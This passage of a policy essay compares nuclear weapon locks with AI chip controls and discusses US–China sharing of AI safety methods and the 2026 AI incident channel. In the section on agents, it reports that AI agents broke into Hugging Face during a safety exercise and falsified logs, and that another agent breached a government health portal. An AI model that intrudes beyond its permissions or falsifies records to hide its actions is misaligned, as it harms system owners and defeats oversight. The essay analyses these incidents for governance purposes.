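| Who orders the lock | The state that owns the weapon | The supplier's government, or the manufacturer | The supplier's government | The participating states together |
| Who is restrained | The owner's troops, allies and thieves | Buyers and resellers | The buyer and the buyer's government | Each state's own developers |
| Who holds the codes | The owner's chain of command | The manufacturer | The supplier's government or the manufacturer | Ideally the states jointly |
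| What a seized device is worth | A whole weapon if the thief defeats the lock | A working chip, one of the thousands needed | Little once the licence expires | Little if the tamper response works |

A government can put PALs on its own warheads to control its officers without giving any power to a foreign state, but if it accepts foreign licences on its chips, another state can shut down its data centres. It would be in much the same position as Ukraine in 1992, which had the warheads while Moscow had the codes. China has no obvious reason to accept this while it can buy or make chips without such a licence, even if those chips are worse.

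What a lock has to withstand also depends on the value of a single seized device. One stolen warhead could destroy a city, so a PAL has to resist a skilled attack on a single weapon, whereas one stolen chip is of little use for training an advanced model. Ansari argues that even a state with excellent laboratories could not afford to take apart thousands of chips individually. Chip controls can therefore tolerate some broken locks, but a flaw shared by all the chips could defeat every lock at once.

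### Objections and replies

Chipmakers have argued that tracking is untested and may not be technically feasible. This objection is now weak for location checks, since Nvidia itself requires customers to use such a tool, but still strong for expiring licences, which nobody has shown to work on an AI chip under attack. Chipmakers also fear losing foreign customers who distrust American products, and the H20 dispute suggests they are right to worry. Supporters of the Chip Security Act can reply that smuggling also does harm. In 2026, prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server company Super Micro over an alleged scheme to smuggle chips to China and deceive on-site inspectors.

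Nvidia's main security argument is that a built-in control creates a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. Its example is the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption chip that gave the American government a way to read users' messages. Researchers soon found serious flaws in it. A hostile state could use a stolen licensing key, for example, to disrupt hospitals or air traffic systems that run on the same chips. Petrie and colleagues respond by proposing an open design and shared authority, which would at least avoid the secrecy of a back door. Ansari adds that the lock need not be perfect if breaking it costs more than obeying the rules, or if an attack leaves evidence that inspectors can find. That is a good reply for devices that only report, but the objection seems stronger for off-switches, because an error or a stolen key could stop chips whose users are following the rules.

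Chinese officials object to hidden functions, and more broadly to depending on the United States. Open designs and inspections can help with hidden functions, as they did when Russian experts read Oracle's code before accepting its software, but they do not reduce dependence. International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors, who check that states do not divert nuclear material, work with those states' consent and cannot switch off a reactor remotely. Petrie and colleagues concede that fully automatic enforcement on the chip is unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as violating their sovereignty.

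American pressure may also weaken the supplier's position over time. Ansari cites a model of export controls in which very strict rules speed up the growth of the rival's own chip industry. If China made enough advanced chips of its own, it would not need American ones, with or without locks. It could still agree to guarantees on both countries' chips, and would then be better placed to build its own guarantee processor and examine the American one, as Russian engineers did with their container monitor. But a guarantee processor, unlike that monitor, has access to everything that enters and leaves the device it guards, so each government would need much more confidence in the other's processor before letting it into its data centres.

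## Sharing AI safety methods between the United States and China

A government needs some power over the hardware to put a lock on a rival's AI chips. Methods for making AI systems safer should be easier to share, because people can describe them in a research paper or a conversation. Some American specialists have compared such methods with the permissive action link (PAL). The comparison fits some methods well, but others are more like the inside of a warhead, because an engineer cannot explain them fully without showing how a particular system works.

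### A permissive action link for AI

Jason Matheny proposed the idea of a permissive action link for AI in 2020, when he directed the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Like the nuclear lock, this would be a safety technique that the United States could give a rival because it prevents accidents without making the rival's systems more powerful. McNaughton's 1962 speech met that standard, since knowing about locks does not make a country's bombs more powerful.

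Matheny served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress, which published its final report in March 2021. Its recommendations included talks with Russia and China on how AI might affect stability in a crisis, and common standards for developing and testing AI-enabled weapons. Those standards are procedures that a government can publish, whereas a PAL for AI would have to be installed by engineers, and nobody has yet agreed on what it would be.

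Matheny later became head of RAND. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) returns to the nuclear precedent and suggests that the United States may again find it in its own interest to keep a competitor safer. It describes technical cooperation as risky and presents discussions of risk management and incident reporting as the safer option.

RAND also credits earlier contact between experts for the American–Soviet success. This explanation fits Russia in the 1990s much better than the Soviet Union in 1962. This matters for AI because a government that thinks it needs years of contact before sharing anything may put off simple explanations it could give now.

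### How much each method reveals

AI safety methods differ greatly in how much a country must reveal to share them. The judgments in the table are rough because each row covers many techniques.

| Method | Is a public description enough? | Do engineers have to work together? | Would it make the recipient's AI more capable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and risk management | Yes | No, but officials have to agree on definitions | Hardly at all |
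| Evaluation of models | For the procedure, but not for the test questions | Sometimes | Yes, if the recipient trains its models on the tests |
| Security of model weights | For most of it | Only to protect a particular data centre | No, but it protects dangerous models too |
| Training and monitoring fitted to one model | Only for the general idea | Usually | Often |

Incident reporting needs the least disclosure. Suppose a company finds that one of its AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, has entered a computer in the other country without permission. The company tells its government, which decides whether the incident is serious enough to warn the other country. A useful warning gives the time, the affected machines and a way to stop the agent. None of this helps anyone build a better model. The weakness the agent exploited is more sensitive, because whoever learns of it can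 use it against other computers. The government could leave it out of the warning, but the victim would then take longer to repair the damage.

Risk management procedures are just as easy to describe. In an if-then commitment, for example, a developer promises to take a particular precaution if a model shows a particular dangerous ability. RAND also suggests discussing "red lines", the levels of ability or misbehaviour that should cause greater concern. Each country could learn from the other. When RAND wrote, all three of China's regulations on AI systems required some form of incident reporting, while American officials were still debating how such a scheme should work.

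An evaluation consists of tasks, software that lets the model attempt them, and a way to score the results. Anyone can publish the general method, but the tasks are harder to share because a developer can train a model on them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and is adjusted to score higher. An evaluation of whether a model can break into computers provides the break-in tasks and automatic scoring needed for this training. RAND gives this as an example of a safety tool that the recipient could turn into a weapon.

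Two governments could partly avoid the problem by agreeing on a test specification and each writing its own questions. The specification might set how many attempts a model gets, which tools it may use, and what counts as success. Each country would then test its own models. The results would be less comparable than with shared questions, and each government would have to trust the results the other reported, but neither would have given the other material that could be used to teach hacking.

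Most of the knowledge needed to protect model weights is ordinary computer security. A developer can encrypt the files, limit how much data leaves the building, and require two employees to approve any copy. The last measure is the same two-person rule used for nuclear weapons, and a description of it conveys almost all there is to know. The layout of one company's defences is more sensitive, since a spy could use it to plan a theft.

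Encryption is a good precedent for sharing security methods openly. In 1997 the American standards agency invited cryptographers from any country to propose a new cipher. They attacked one another's designs in public, and two Belgians won with a cipher now used around the world. A buyer who distrusts the United States can still use it, because it keeps data secret even though everyone knows how it works. The open process matters because the same agency later approved a random-number generator, promoted by the National Security Agency, in which researchers found what was very probably a back door. Chinese experts would remember that if American officials offered them finished security software.

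Better protection for Chinese model weights would keep dangerous models away from criminals and terrorists, but it would also make it harder for American intelligence to learn what those models can do. Several leading Chinese companies publish model weights, and better protection would make no difference to those models.

The safety methods that go deepest into an AI system shape or monitor a particular model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and the developer adjusts the first model until its answers get high ratings. The technique can make a model refuse to help build a bomb, but RAND points out that it can equally make a model follow the Chinese Communist Party's ideology. It also makes models better at doing what users ask, so it is hard to separate safety work from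 product improvement.

Some monitoring techniques examine the numbers inside a model as it works, searching for patterns that tend to accompany behavior such as deception. Different models represent the same idea in different patterns, so engineers have to fit the monitor to each model, which requires access to its weights. An American team could explain the principle in an afternoon. To make the monitor work on a Chinese model, the team would need access to the model or would have to guide Chinese engineers through a long series of attempts. In Ding's theory, this kind of work requires earlier cooperation.

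Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a model, is meant to give developers better evidence that a system is safe. RAND notes that in a few cases its discoveries have inspired new designs that run more efficiently without being any safer. Efficient designs are especially valuable to Chinese companies, which are short of advanced chips because of American export controls.

### Which technical areas might still suit rivals

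RAND's preference for non-technical subjects may be too cautious. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) argue in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that the risks and benefits of cooperation depend on the area. For several areas, they ask whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information, or give one side an opportunity to do harm. They conclude that verification mechanisms and protocols may be particularly suitable.

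Protocols are agreed procedures for tasks such as running a test or handling an incident, so the two analyses reach much the same conclusion about them. They differ on verification, which means checking that another state is keeping an agreement. This work is technical and sometimes involves on-chip mechanisms, but rivals have an unusual reason to do it together. A test designed only by Americans would do little to reassure Beijing, however good it was, because Chinese officials would suspect a trick, much as the Russian military distrusted American container monitors.

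Designing verification tools jointly is still risky, because an engineer who helps build one also learns how to cheat it. But both sides would learn this, and they could use the knowledge to find weaknesses before relying on the tool.

### Agents that broke into other people's computers

The danger of an AI accident across borders became much more concrete in 2026. In July, during what was supposed to be a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they were doing. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* describes this and a later case, in which Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government portal for health data.

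Both cases involved American systems, and neither is known to have harmed China. But they gave Beijing a motive to talk, because the next such agent could enter a Chinese network. Chinese defenders would see an intrusion coming from American servers and have to decide quickly whether a company had lost control of its software or the American government was attacking. Washington also has a motive to talk, because it does not want China to retaliate for an accident and because a Chinese agent could just as easily break into an American hospital.

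Kennedy faced a similar difficulty over the missiles in Cuba. An officer would have had to decide to fire those missiles, but an AI agent may act without any person having decided that it should.

Governments also worry about deliberate misuse by others. Before the September summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had discussed uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state actors, according to Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026). Attacks by non-state actors are probably the easier subject. American–Chinese nuclear cooperation also concentrated on keeping nuclear material from thieves, which did not require either government to discuss how it might use its own weapons.

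### One channel with two names

The United States and China held a dialogue on AI in September 2026, during trade talks in the United States led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng. China's commerce ministry called it the two countries' first dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the ministry as placing it under their economic and trade consultation mechanism. It was the first under that mechanism, but American and Chinese officials had already met on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

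Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, along with a communication channel for SI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day but called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and a channel for AI incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by November 2026", while the State Council expected it "in November 2026". Both statements appear in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

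"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders agreed to use it. The Chinese foreign ministry was more reserved, saying in a statement quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* that China attached importance to the American position and "respects the US side's wording". The difference is mostly one of politeness, but the term could cause trouble in an emergency. Many researchers use "superintelligence" only for systems far more capable than any human, and an official who read the American text that way might think it did not cover an ordinary AI agent in a hospital network.

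The White House document did not specify how the channel would work, which agencies would run it or which incidents would justify using it. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

Experts who spoke to VOA suggested different thresholds for a warning. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce many more alerts, including some about trivial break-ins, while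 Chan's might delay the warning until after the harm had occurred.

Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Otherwise officials may learn of an accident from the press, too late to warn anyone. The channel's usefulness therefore depends partly on domestic rules, and Trump said at the time of the September summit that he was reluctant to add new ones.

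### Whether the November exchange took place

On 10 November Bessent described a somewhat broader agenda. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. If officials exchange testing practices, the dialogue will move from incident reports to evaluation, where one side can more easily give away something useful.

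Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the American Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and always keep AI under human control. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the leaders announced no major breakthrough.

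Bessent later told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. If he is right, this goes further than the November 2024 agreement between President Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But an unwritten promise about "military decisions" leaves much undefined, such as whether a soldier who approves a machine's list of targets in two seconds has taken part.

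The exchange of experts promised in the September statements was separate from the leaders' meeting. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, gives the date of the exchange as 27 November and says that both sides had confirmed it. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month. Neither government appears to have published an account of a meeting on the 27th, so it is unclear whether the talks took place.

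Expectations for the talks were low. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the results of the September summit might already be close to the most the current relationship would allow. Because the talks are part of the trade mechanism, disputes over tariffs and chips could also disrupt them. The trade truce between the two countries runs only until January.

### Where the comparison with locks breaks down

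In 1962 the American government knew something about locks on nuclear weapons that the Soviet Union perhaps did not. It has much less unshared knowledge to offer China on AI safety. Researchers publish most of their work on AI safety, and no law makes that work secret from the start, as the Atomic Energy Act does with nuclear weapon data. Chinese researchers read these papers and write their own. The research group Concordia AI, cited in a Jewish World Review column, found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on the safety of the most advanced systems rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026. If an American official offered China a published technique, Chinese researchers might already have improved it.

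Private companies own much of what AI researchers do not publish, including exact training methods, test questions, and records of internal failures. The American government owned its warheads and could decide what to disclose about them, but it cannot simply hand over a company's trade secrets. Companies have little reason to volunteer them, since Chinese competitors would benefit and an honest list of failures could frighten customers. Any serious exchange would therefore need the consent of companies in both countries, or laws that compel them to share.

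AI safety methods are also far less reliable than a lock. Suppose a developer runs a model 1,000 times and sees no dangerous behaviour. If the true rate of dangerous behaviour is *p*, the chance of seeing none in 1,000 independent runs is (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.003. The developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 1,000. A model that handles a million tasks a day could still fail dangerously up to 3,000 times daily. The developer would need about three million clean runs to show with the same confidence, by testing alone, that the rate is below one in a million, the American limit on the chance of a warhead detonating in an accident.

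Warhead designers avoid this problem by basing their argument on a few simple barriers that they can test separately. Nobody can yet divide a large AI model into parts that can be tested that way. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in use, which may be false if it can recognise a test. Each new model may also behave differently, so the developer has to start over, while a good lock can stay in a warhead for decades.

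A deeper difference is that a PAL restrains people, who get no help from the bomb, while an AI agent can itself look for a way around its limits. The agents that broke into Hugging Face and altered the logs behaved more like dishonest insiders than faulty switches. A shared technique that works on today's models could fail on a more capable one, and the country that supplied it might get some of the blame.

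### Safer systems and wider use

RAND's main objection to sharing technical safety methods is that these "seatbelts and brakes" may help Chinese organisations drive faster and more dangerously. There was a similar worry about nuclear weapons, that a good lock would tempt a rival to keep them ready to fire. RAND fears that China would soon put more controllable AI into critical civilian systems and its armed forces, and become a stronger competitor. If the systems were only slightly safer, they might also start a military crisis or cause an accident that spreads beyond China.

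As with the locks, a method that makes each use of an AI system safer can lead to more failures overall if people then use the system more. Suppose a system handles a million tasks a day and fails badly in 1 out of 10,000, or 100 times a day. A new method cuts the rate to 1 in 100,000, or 10 failures a day. If people then trust the system with 20 times as many tasks, it fails 200 times a day, twice the original number. Nuclear weapons can be kept ready for at most the whole year, but the use of AI has no such fixed limit. The new tasks may also be more dangerous, such as helping to run a power grid, which people would not have trusted the earlier version to do.

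This objection is strongest where unreliability is the main obstacle to using AI, as it may be in the military. It is weaker for commercial products, because companies have been deploying AI agents with known faults for profit and would presumably continue without American safety methods. If so, better methods reduce the harm, just as a lock reduces the risk when a state would have assembled its weapons anyway.

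### The case for sharing anyway

Supporters of cooperation often reply that withholding American techniques gains little because Chinese researchers could discover most of them on their own. RAND partly agrees but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. This argument is convincing for new training techniques that also make a model more useful. It is weak for a reporting form or a list of red lines, because delaying these gives the United States no advantage and may leave both countries without a warning when they need one.

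American and Chinese nuclear specialists agreed in general that theft was bad, but they still needed years to settle what their words meant. Work on AI safety could face the same difficulty, although some supporters think the hard part is already done. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* argues, perhaps correctly, that experts in both countries already agree in very general terms on the harmful uses of AI and on reasonable countermeasures. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) recommends that the two governments work out how to define an urgent safety concern, as well as share research.

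Gilad Abiri suggests in Caixin that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This topic would suit the dialogue well, because each country could compare its rules with the other's without giving the other access to its models. It also addresses the weakness that Triolo noticed, since duties on domestic developers would give officials something to report abroad.

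American experts also now have a Chinese AI safety body to talk to. In January 2025, RAND said that China had no official national counterpart to the American AI safety institute, though it did not think this ruled out contact with other Chinese bodies. Soon afterwards, a group of prominent Chinese researchers and institutions formed the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, call its emergence a pivotal moment but warn that it faces substantial challenges at home as well as geopolitical tensions. Regular meetings with the association could build the relationships that deeper technical work would later need. But an espionage scandal could make every earlier conversation look suspicious and end the meetings, as happened with the nuclear laboratories' meetings in 1999.

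The most modest proposal involves very little sharing. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) calls it "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer instead of waiting for a joint programme. He also thinks each side needs some knowledge of what the other is doing. Otherwise, he writes in a passage that Jewish World Review quotes, leaders will "understandably assume the worst" and suspect that the other side has given up on safety to win the race.

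Working in parallel, like the fail-safe reviews that American and Pakistani experts have discussed, avoids nearly all the risks of handing over technology. However, if neither government lets outsiders confirm its claims, it will be hard to tell from abroad whether a country has worked hard on safety or only says it has. The verification tools that Bucknall and colleagues favour could help, but someone would have to build them first, which would take the kind of joint project that working in parallel is meant to make unnecessary.
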